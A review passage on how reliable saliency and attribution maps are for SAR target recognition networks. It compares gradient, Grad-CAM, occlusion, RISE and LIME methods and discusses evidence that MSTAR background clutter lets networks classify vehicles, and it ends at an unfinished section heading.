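# Reliability of saliency and attribution explanations for target recognition neural networks

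## Target recognition networks and the methods that explain them

A target recognition network is a neural network that assigns a class, such as a type of vehicle, ship or aircraft, to an object in a sensor image. The image may come from an ordinary camera, an infrared sensor, or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from the echoes that a moving radar collects along its flight path. *PAHD* (2024), a paper on a SAR network, explains that in military use the class of a vehicle helps determine whether it belongs to an ally or an enemy, and commanding officers then make the final decision. Its network reached 99.2% accuracy on MSTAR, a public 1990s dataset of radar images of military vehicles. Researchers have tested most SAR recognition networks on this dataset.

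A figure like that does not show how the network arrives at its answers. It might respond to the vehicle, or to the field where the vehicle was parked when the data were collected. The field would be a spurious feature, or shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the class in the collected data but has no lasting connection with the target. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a car classifier that responds to the highway behind the car, and note that nothing in ordinary training prevents this.

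Test accuracy does not expose a shortcut either, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) showed this with text in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. It had learned words from the message headers, such as "Posting". A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on new sources.

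An attribution method gives each pixel or region a score for its part in the network's output, and colouring the pixels by their scores produces a saliency map. A reviewer must judge whether a system's classifier is reliable before the system enters use. The map is meant to help the reviewer see if the network recognises the background instead of the target.

### From chip to class

A recognition network usually receives a chip, a small image cut out around one target, rather than a whole scene. *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence, in which one stage finds candidate objects, a second discards false alarms, and the recognition stage classifies what is left. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) uses chips of 128 × 128 pixels in ten classes, with 2,747 for training and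 2,425 for testing.

The network outputs one score per class, which the software usually converts into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A plain ten-class network has no "none of these" class, so it labels even a chip of empty ground as a vehicle.

*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) divides fifty years of SAR target recognition into template-based, model-based and deep learning methods, and credits deep learning with a large gain in performance over the last decade. Deep learning methods are less transparent than the older ones, for which engineers chose the features by hand (such as the distribution of scattering points or the shape of the shadow) and so knew what the system measured.

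### Reading a radar image

A visible-light camera records reflected light, and an infrared camera records mostly heat. A tank with a warm engine looks different in infrared from the same tank when cold, but it normally keeps an outline that a person can recognise. Both cameras form their images through a lens. SAR forms images without one, and they do not reliably show a recognisable outline of the vehicle.

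A SAR image records the energy that separate parts of an object scatter back to the radar. Guo and colleagues describe the result as a collection of discrete points and lines. A corner between two metal plates can return a very bright point, while a large smooth surface tilted away from the radar returns almost nothing, so whole parts of a vehicle may be missing from the image. Because the radar illuminates the scene from the side, the vehicle blocks the pulse from reaching the ground behind it. This leaves a dark area, the radar shadow, whose outline depends on the vehicle's shape and the viewing angle. Clutter, the radar return from ground and vegetation, surrounds the vehicle and its shadow. Speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interference between echoes, covers the image, and tall structures can appear displaced towards the radar, an effect called layover.

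An untrained person cannot check a saliency map against a SAR chip, because the bright points do not resemble a turret or a track, and their pattern changes when the radar views the same tank from another direction. In a photograph of a dog, by contrast, anyone can see whether the coloured patch lies on the dog. Guo and colleagues add that manual labelling of SAR images is highly error-prone and that interpretation still depends heavily on experienced analysts.

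The word "background" is also ambiguous, because it can cover both the vehicle's shadow and the surrounding clutter. The shadow changes with the vehicle that casts it, while the clutter does not depend on the vehicle. A map that highlights pixels beside the bright points could therefore be marking either a valid cue or a spurious one.

### Methods that use gradients

A network computes each class score from the pixels by a long chain of simple operations, so software can also compute how quickly the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. With S(x) as the score of the chosen class for the image x, the simplest saliency map is

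M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Such maps tend to be noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two possible reasons. The scattered pixels might matter to the network, or the gradient might fluctuate sharply with changes in the image too small to mean anything. Their method is based on the second explanation. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps. Noise at 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well when judged by eye, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the map.

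Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps of 200 images by eye because no ground truth existed for what a map should look like. One of their two criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object and leave the background dark. This criterion is unsuitable for a reviewer who suspects that a network uses the background, because if the suspicion is right, a faithful map would fail it.

Plain gradients also have a blind spot. Suppose that a score rises with the strength of some cue until the strength reaches 1, and stays flat from there on. At strength 2 a slight change does nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the cue disappeared. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline image x′, typically all black, fades the real image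 in by small steps, and accumulates the gradients along the way. For pixel i and network output F, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions always add up to the change in the score, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the average gradient.

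With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel receives no attribution, however the network uses it. This is a problem for radar images, where shadows are black. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point about maps multiplied by the image, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The networks in question are mostly convolutional: their layers produce feature maps, which are small grids recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer and first compute a weight for each, the average gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of that map:

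αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

They then add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

A cell is bright if patterns that raise the class score are active there. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes cells that lower the class score. The resulting map has the same number of cells as the feature maps, 14 × 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, and software stretches it over the image. For a chip of 128 × 128 pixels, a layer that follows four halvings of the resolution gives an 8 × 8 grid. Each cell then covers 16 × 16 pixels, which can include vehicle edge, shadow and clutter together.

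Guo and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a simple MSTAR network that classified 93.80% of the test chips correctly. The network correctly classified a chip of a T-72 tank, and the map covered some of the background as well as the tank. The map does not show whether the network used the background as a shortcut, and Guo and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They wrote that one would have to assess the soundness of the decision from the physics of SAR, and they proposed fitting a physical model of scattering points to whatever region a map highlights.

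*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) finds that Grad-CAM-type maps could still cover the attended region more completely and preserve more detail of the target. These improvements would make a map easier to read, but they would not make it more accurate if the network in fact depended on clutter.

### Methods that hide parts of the image

The other approach is to change the image and see how the network's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked almost exactly the reviewer's question, whether a classifier identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. They used a method called occlusion, moving a grey square across the image and recording the output at each position. A large drop in the score means that the covered region mattered. As *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive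 Learning* (2022) observes, the test requires no access to the network's structure, weights or gradients.

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides many regions at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out the procedure. The software draws a coarse grid, switches its cells on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the image by this mask, runs the network, and repeats the whole thing a large number of times. With M as the random mask and ⊙ as pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the score of pixel i is

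aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

where E stands for the average over masks. Apart from the soft edges, this is simply the average output of the network when pixel i is visible.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small model to the large one. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and collects the network's output f(z) for each altered image z. Then it looks for a linear function g of the patches (present = 1, greyed out = 0) that comes close to those outputs, by minimising

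Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

with the weight π(z) larger for altered images that stay close to the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation, usually cut down to a handful of patches. If the network behaves in a strongly non-linear way even near the image in question, no linear function will describe it well, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop only because an image with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data. On a SAR chip, a flat grey square lacks even the speckle that real ground would produce. The same concern applies to every method in this family.

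| Method | What a high score means | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | A slight change in this pixel would move the class score a lot | Weights, to compute gradients |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel accounts for much of the rise in score from the baseline image | Weights, to compute gradients |
| Grad-CAM | Patterns that raise the class score are active in this region | Weights and internal feature maps |
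| Occlusion | The score falls when something covers this region | Outputs only |
| RISE | The score is high, on average, when this pixel is visible | Outputs only |
| LIME | This patch has a large coefficient in the fitted linear function | Outputs only |

If a manufacturer delivers a sealed program, only occlusion, RISE and LIME remain available to a reviewer. They work best if the program reports its scores and not just the predicted class.

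### Two cues where one would do

Hiding one region at a time can fail completely, and it takes very little arithmetic to show it. Suppose that a network's score for "T-72" is the larger of two numbers. One measures how far the target resembles a T-72, and the other how far the clutter resembles the ground on which the T-72s stood during data collection:

score = max(target, clutter)

A network could score a chip by taking the larger of two numbers, one for the vehicle and one for the clutter. If both numbers equal 1 and hiding a region sets its number to 0, hiding either region alone leaves the score at max(1, 0) = 1. An occlusion map that hides one region at a time therefore assigns no importance to either, even though hiding both lowers the score to 0.

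The measurements in this example are correct, but a score that stays at 1 with the vehicle gone does not show that the vehicle is unimportant. A more useful interpretation is that the clutter is sufficient for the answer, and that this network would find a T-72 on an empty piece of the same ground. Experimenters interpret region controls this way when they remove or replace the target or the background and measure accuracy again.

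Methods that hide several regions together do better on the example. If each mask keeps each region with probability one half, RISE gives both regions a score of 1, against an average of 0.75 over all masks, and an unweighted LIME-style linear fit gives each a coefficient of ½. Gradients do worse because, if the clutter number drops to 0.9, both the plain gradient and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give the target all the credit, although the clutter alone would still produce a score of 0.9. Shapley values, which average a region's contribution over every order in which the regions can be added, are then 0.55 for the target and 0.45 for the clutter.

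Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a Shapley-type method on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. One method gives all the credit to one input, and the other divides it equally. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Dividing credit is also a problem outside toy examples. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a feature-removal procedure on decision trees whose important features they knew. The procedure removes one feature at a time, and it did poorly because removing a single feature often left the prediction unchanged.

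### Plausible, faithful, helpful

Three questions about a saliency map are easy to confuse: whether it looks plausible, whether it accurately shows what the network relied on, and whether it helps the people who use it.

A map is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it shows what the network's output depends on, even if it looks odd. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language systems, makes this distinction and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. In target recognition, a map would be dangerous if it neatly highlighted the tank when the network depended on the grass.

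Much of this work has nonetheless judged explanations mainly by their plausibility. Chaszczewicz (2023) finds in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that researchers first compared saliency methods chiefly by appearance, with no guarantee that the maps corresponded to what the model did. The 2025 review *Explaining What Machines See* still counts it in favour of RISE that its smooth maps agree better with human explanations. In SAR research, *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* measured accuracy and resistance to noise quantitatively but assessed explainability by showing and discussing sample Grad-CAM maps.

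Faithfulness is harder to measure, since nobody has the correct map to compare with. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with these maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. (A value of 1 would mean that both maps rank the regions identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.) Grad-CAM did better, but its agreement was still weak. Occlusion is also a flawed reference, because it misses both of two cues whenever either is enough for the network, as covering one leaves the other visible. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or from side effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

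Experiments with people are needed to find out whether a map helps them. In the best known of these, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

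This is evidence that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but the conditions were favorable. The experimenters had built in the shortcut and confirmed it on the 60 photographs, so they did not need LIME to discover it. Nearly half of the students suspected snow before they saw any explanation. Everyone saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment did not measure how often the same display would make people distrust a good one.

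*LIMEtree* (2020) also raises a technical doubt. If LIME hides a patch of snow by filling it with its average colour, the off-white result still resembles snow, and the score may barely change. LIMEtree's figures seem to come from a general-purpose classifier that distinguishes many breeds of dog, so they do not overturn the original finding, but they do show that a spurious cue can survive the attempt to hide it. This is a concern for clutter because patches of ground often look alike.

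In a less staged case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on images from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles, and a count of the training images found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. They could infer a possible cause from the maps, then confirm it with the count and the retraining, because anyone can recognise hair or a face in a highlighted region. Highlighted clutter in an MSTAR chip is much harder to interpret, and even an experienced analyst would have to test by other means whether that patch of ground affected the classification.

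## How much of vehicle recognition in radar images comes from the background

Evidence that the ground in MSTAR images can identify the vehicle is older than Grad-CAM, LIME or RISE. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits it to Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005), who showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and warned against expecting similar results in real conditions.

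Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, made the same complaint about convolutional networks. Most of these networks used only the centre of each chip, which removes much of the clutter but not all of it, so their published accuracy may be higher than they would reach in operation. Shaya reports that Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on clutter alone, and that it classified over 40% of the chips correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

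### Why grass can identify a tank

Sandia National Laboratory collected MSTAR with a radar that resolved details of about 30 cm. The standard test has ten classes: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train networks on image chips taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground) and test them on chips taken at 15°. Both sets therefore show similar scenes from almost the same angle.

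All of those scenes are flat grassland. But grass is not uniform to a radar, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out, because its height, density and water content change how it scatters the pulse. They identify two properties of the clutter that differ between vehicle classes and stay much the same from training to test. One is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it:

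SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target pixel / mean clutter pixel)

If a vehicle is four times as bright as its surroundings, the ratio is about 12 decibels. A network can rely on the typical ratio for each class without scoring worse on the test, because the test chips have similar ratios. The other property is texture, the spatial pattern of brighter and darker points. Li and colleagues used Shapley values for whole regions to measure the clutter's share of the credit. When they randomised the ratio, that share fell, but the larger networks kept using the texture.

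The reason the ground differs from class to class is unknown. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain it are not public.

### Hiding regions from a trained network

A network that can learn from clutter alone might still ignore clutter when a vehicle is present. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this by hiding parts of the test images from a network they had trained on whole chips. The network was AlexNet, a convolutional design for photographs that they had adapted to MSTAR. Using SARbake, a published set of outlines that marks the target, shadow and clutter, they set one or two of these regions to black in every test chip and ran the network again without retraining it.

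The table gives the percentage of chips that the network classified correctly, for all ten classes together and for three classes whose results differ sharply. The BTR-70 is an armoured personnel carrier, the D7 is a bulldozer, and the ZSU is an anti-aircraft vehicle.

| Visible regions | All ten classes | BTR-70 | D7 | ZSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter (target hidden) | 27 | 29 | 0 | 4 |
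| Target and clutter (shadow hidden) | 65 | 98 | 15 | 72 |
| Target and shadow (clutter hidden) | 33 | 5 | 87 | 99 |
| Target alone | 34 | 6 | 88 | 99 |
| Shadow alone | 16 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| Clutter alone | 23 | 70 | 0 | 4 |

Over all classes, hiding the ground reduced recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effects differed greatly between classes. The network recognised the ZSU with the ground hidden and failed when the vehicle was hidden, as a user would hope. The BTR-70 results were nearly the reverse, with a score of 6% on the vehicle alone and 70% on the clutter alone. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the correlation between training and test clutter can explain the BTR-70 result. A reviewer who tested the network only on the ZSU would miss its reliance on clutter for the BTR-70.

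If each region simply added its own evidence, showing the network more of the original chip should not reduce recognition as much as it sometimes did. The network recognised 88% of the D7 chips from the bulldozer alone, but only 15% when the clutter was also visible. For the BTR-70, recognition fell from 70% with the clutter alone to 29% when the shadow was restored.

The black filling may partly explain the D7's high scores. Most of the chip is black in all three conditions without clutter, and the D7 scores at least 80% in each, so the network may tend to answer "D7" when an image is mostly black. The network also identified the ZIL truck 97% of the time from clutter alone, and Belloni and colleagues raise the possibility that it chooses the ZIL whenever it is uncertain. A network that answered "ZIL" to every chip would score 100% on that class and about 10% overall, so such a default could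 account for roughly 10 of the 23 percentage points of accuracy that the network achieved on clutter alone. Counting how often it mistook other vehicles for a ZIL would show whether it has this default.

Black is also an awkward fill for radar images because it resembles shadow. Blacking out the target makes a chip look a little like one with an oddly shaped shadow, and blacking out the shadow hardly changes the chip, which may be one reason the network did best with only the shadow hidden. Belloni and colleagues proposed filling the hidden regions with values that follow the distribution of real clutter. Li and colleagues used random noise chosen to differ from all three regions.

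SARbake's vehicle outlines can also be inaccurate. They come from three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles, and Li and colleagues warn that some do not match the actual images, which could leave part of a vehicle in the region labelled clutter. Even a perfect outline would miss multipath echoes, which bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning to the radar. These echoes arrive late, so they can appear outside the vehicle. They carry information about its height and structure, so a network that uses them is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

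### Training on what remains

Shaya trains a new network for each kind of masked chip to avoid showing a network unfamiliar images. Each is a ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network that starts from weights learned on photographs, and every result is an average over three training runs. ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips and 74.9% when the central 64 × 64 pixels were set to zero in both training and testing. It still scored 73.3% with the central 96 × 96 pixels set to zero, which leaves only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip.

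MSTAR vehicles measure roughly 40 × 40 pixels, so the frame lies well outside them. Faulty outlines and multipath are therefore poor explanations for the score, especially since widening the hidden square from 64 to 96 pixels changed it so little. Shadow is harder to rule out. At a 15° depression angle on level ground, a vehicle's shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high. A square mask does not match the shadow's shape, so the tip of a tall vehicle's shadow might reach the frame.

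Overall brightness probably contributes little, because Shaya rescales each chip by its visible pixels, which removes most brightness differences between patches of ground. The remaining differences are mainly in texture. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch also used texture, scoring 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% on an 8-pixel frame, although it reached only 80.6% on whole chips.

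The same method gave 98.5% when the network was given only the central 64 × 64 square with the vehicle in it, whereas Belloni and colleagues' AlexNet had scored 34% on the target alone. The figures measure different things because the networks were trained on different images. AlexNet was trained on whole chips and then tested on vehicles cut out against black, which its training had not included. Its low score could mean that it depended on the clutter or that the black surroundings disrupted classification, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Shaya's network was trained only on the central squares, so it could learn whatever in them distinguished the classes. Its high score shows that the square contains enough information to tell the vehicles apart, but not that a network trained on whole chips uses that information.

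Another difference is that Shaya's "target only" chips include some background. A vehicle of 40 × 40 pixels fills less than 40% of a 64 × 64 square, and the rest is ground or shadow. But networks can also do well on much tighter cut-outs if they train on them. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing (2018) reached 97.2% on targets separated with segmentation masks, and 77.0% on shadows alone. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two standard networks with only the central 40 × 40 pixels visible, and these beat the same networks trained on whole chips. Training is therefore the more likely reason for most of the gap between 34% and 98.5%, although the choice of network may have contributed.

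Dong and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they widened the visible square from 40 pixels to 128. They concluded that the background interferes with learning and cannot help recognition, because it has no meaningful connection with the vehicle. The clutter-only results contradict the claim that it cannot help. Within MSTAR, the background helps a great deal when the network has nothing else to use, and Shaya's network was slightly more accurate with the background (99.1%) than with most of it removed (98.5%).

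The background's score of 73.3% is not its share of the recognition, since the scores for the vehicle and the background add up to over 170%. Much of the information in the two is redundant.

### A newer dataset with more than one field

ATRNet-STAR is a much larger public dataset than MSTAR and was meant to be harder. It covers 40 models of civilian vehicle, mostly cars, vans, buses and trucks, at four depression angles from 15° to 60° and in five scenes: sandstone, bare soil, a factory, an urban area and woodland. The ATRNet-STAR paper criticised MSTAR for its single grass field and for the false correlation between target and background.

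Shaya ran the same controls on it, centring an 80 × 80 square on each vehicle. In the standard test, which mixes all the scenes, the network scored 90.8% on whole chips, 87.3% on the square alone, and 63.3% with the square blank. Guessing among 40 classes gives 2.5%. These vehicles are not always in the middle of the chip, so the network might also have used their position to identify them. To check this, Shaya trained another network on only the position of the blank square. It scored 5.2%, which rules out position as the main explanation.

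The 63.3% may have a simpler explanation than the 73.3% on MSTAR, because the official standard test splits the chips at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya warns in the preprint that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and refuses to re-split any data at random for that reason, but the official split is already random. The same patch of ground can therefore appear in both training and test chips, seen from slightly different directions. Some of the network's success may come from memorising individual patches, which would be even less useful than recognising a type of field.

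A second official test is more relevant to a reviewer. The network is trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and is then tested on recognising vehicles in the factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network sees | Accuracy on held-back chips from the training scenes (%) | Accuracy in new scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle square only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
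| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Position of the square only | 6.9 | 5.2 |

In the training scenes, the background is highly informative, partly because only 11 of the 40 vehicle models appear on bare soil. A network that recognises bare soil can therefore rule out the other 29. Almost all of this information disappears in the new scenes. There, the network that saw only the vehicle square did 8 points better than the one that saw whole chips, and it was ahead in each of the three scenes. Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network in the new scenes, which is a reasonable inference from these numbers.

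Those 8 points are small beside the total loss, however. Accuracy on whole chips fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and it still fell by 64 with everything outside the square removed. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause or come from background inside the square. The square contains plenty of background, because the median vehicle box is 45 × 45 pixels and fills only about a third of it. The vehicle's own echoes may also change with the ground beneath it. The experiment supports the suspicion raised in the ATRNet-STAR paper that background interference lowers accuracy in new scenes, but it does not show that interference is the main cause.

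### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt-Small learned its first features from photographs. One might expect a network trained on many radar images to rely more on the vehicle. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that has learned general features from a large collection of images and that others can adapt to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 SAR images by hiding parts of each image and having it reconstruct them.

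The network that had learned to reconstruct hidden terrain was about as accurate as ConvNeXt on whole chips (99.1% for both on MSTAR, and 91.3% against 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR). On background alone it was clearly more accurate, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR, and it led in every training run. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that learning to reconstruct hidden terrain may have made the network good at representing terrain.

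Shaya describes this as SARATR-X relying more on the background, but the experiment shows only that SARATR-X is better at extracting class information from clutter when trained on background alone. A version trained on whole chips may not use that ability. Hiding the clutter from such a version, as Belloni and colleagues did with AlexNet, would be a more direct test. When the scene changed, removing the background raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0 points. The difference is consistent with SARATR-X using the background somewhat more, but it hardly proves it.

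The comparison is also limited to one foundation model and one way of adapting it, and Shaya had to enlarge the chips from 128 to 224 pixels to fit the network. When the scene changed, SARATR-X did worse than ConvNeXt in this comparison but better in the ATRNet-STAR paper (19.5% against 16.5%), so the ranking depends on the details of training.

Several groups using different classifiers have found that MSTAR clutter predicts the class, and Shaya's work on MSTAR is a replication. The newer region controls on ATRNet-STAR and SARATR-X come only from this single-author preprint, which is one reason to trust them less. Its code is public, so another group could repeat them fairly easily.

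### Four region controls compared

Experimenters can also keep the vehicle and replace the ground around it. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they swapped the clutter in the test chips. Swapping the clutter avoids large black areas, and the result resembles a normal chip, but a visible seam or a mismatch in brightness could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

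| Control | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: hide a region from a trained network | Whether this network still gives the right answer without the region | Whether a fall in accuracy comes from the lost region or from the unfamiliar filling | Belloni and colleagues: 98% falls to 33% without clutter |
| Retraining: train and test on one region only | Whether the region contains enough information to tell the classes apart in this dataset | Whether a network trained on whole chips uses that information | Shaya: 73.3% from the edge of MSTAR chips |
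| Swapping backgrounds: put other clutter around the same target | Whether the network's answers change with the ground | Whether a change comes from the new ground or from flaws in the composite image | Geng and colleagues: 50–60% on MSTAR |
| Changing scene: record the vehicles somewhere else | How well the network copes with real ground that it has not seen | How much of the loss is due to the background, since other things change with the scene | Shaya: 22.8% on ATRNet-STAR |

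Swapping backgrounds allows a check that a black mask does not, because the wrong answers are informative as well as the overall accuracy. If a T-72 is placed on ground from the BTR-70 chips and the network answers "BTR-70" far more often than any other wrong class, it is relying on the ground. A clumsy composite is an unlikely explanation, since there is no reason for a seam to cause that particular error.

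The controls also differ in what they require. Masking and swapping need only test images and the network's outputs, so a reviewer could apply them to a program whose internal workings are hidden. Changing the scene also requires a new radar collection, which is expensive. Retraining requires the training data and procedure, so in practice the manufacturer would have to do it. Shaya argues that developers should retrain routinely, because each test takes only two extra training runs, and should publish background-only accuracy, target-only accuracy and the mask size beside every headline figure.

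## Saliency and Shapley studies of MSTAR networks that disagree

Heiligers and Huizing (2018) applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR network with 97.6% accuracy and found, as Shaya reports, that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth, 2022) applied the three methods in its title (SHAP estimates Shapley values) to another MSTAR network and concluded that the network used only target information and that "the clutter plays no role in it".

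The groups trained different networks, so both could be right. But a reviewer normally receives one set of maps for one network and needs to know whether another team using similar methods could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Clutter for six classes or for none

*Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images* (Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi, 2020) lists the Heiligers and Huizing network as small. It had four convolutional layers, two pooling layers that shrink the feature maps, and a final layer that computes the class scores. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% accuracy on cut-out vehicles, 0.4 points lower than on whole chips. If their Grad-CAM maps were faithful, the original network used clutter for six classes even though the vehicles alone could support almost the same accuracy.

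Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth worked at Fraunhofer FHR, a German radar research institute that already knew networks could rely on the background to classify targets. Its *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence* describes an analysis of public radar data on ten targets in a field, which matches MSTAR. The vehicles stayed in place between the flights that supplied the training and test images, so a network could have classified a tank by the tree next to it. The institute produced heat maps and took them as confirmation that its networks analysed the targets and not the background.

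Showing that clutter plays no role takes stronger evidence than showing that it plays some role. If the maps highlight the ground in many chips of one class, a reviewer has reason to suspect the clutter and can check with a region control. A map that leaves the ground dark shows that the network ignores clutter only if the method highlights the ground whenever the network uses it, which Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP do not guarantee. The abstract of Panati and colleagues' paper mentions these three methods but no region control. Swapping the clutter in the test chips would directly test whether the network uses it.

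Researchers also disagree about what a bright background in a saliency map means. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* reports that Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some radar images when applied to ResNet50, a common 50-layer network. It attributes this to the way SAR forms images and so treats the bright background as a fault in the map. Heiligers and Huizing treated the same kind of result as a fault in the network, and the map is compatible with either reading.

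### What a four-by-four grid can show

ResNets normally halve the resolution five times, so Grad-CAM has a grid of only 4 × 4 cells for a 128 × 128 pixel chip. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, and an MSTAR vehicle is about 40 pixels long.

The grid also splits a centred vehicle across the four middle cells, which meet at the centre of the chip. A vehicle of 40 × 40 pixels covers a 20 × 20 corner of each, or 39% of the cell. If a network uses only the vehicle and the map correctly highlights only these four cells, 61% of the highlighted 64 × 64 pixel square is still ground or shadow. A network that used only the ground within a dozen pixels of the vehicle could produce the same map. After the software stretches and smooths the grid, both maps would show a round patch over the vehicle, and a reviewer might find either one reassuring.

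A coarse grid is a weak reason to dismiss the Heiligers and Huizing result, however. If the two pooling layers in their network each halved the resolution and nothing else reduced it, a 128-pixel chip would give a 32 × 32 grid with cells 4 pixels wide, which could separate a vehicle from the clutter around it. Coarseness is a more serious problem for a claim that a deep network ignores clutter, because the vehicle shares cells with the ground beside it.

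LIME and SHAP do not use this grid, but the patches of pixels they usually score can also contain both vehicle and ground. Mandeep and colleagues used LIME on an eight-class MSTAR network with 98.78% accuracy and outlined the regions that contributed to its answers. They had resized every image to 200 × 200 pixels, although some classes had images as small as 54 × 54 and others had images of 198 × 198. Enlarging a small image to nearly four times its width makes its speckle smoother and coarser, so the network could have used the amount of blur to separate some classes. Mandeep and colleagues did not test for this, and LIME could not easily have revealed it. The blur would be present in every patch, including those on the vehicle, so an outline around the vehicle would not rule out that the network used blur.

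### The same data with different training

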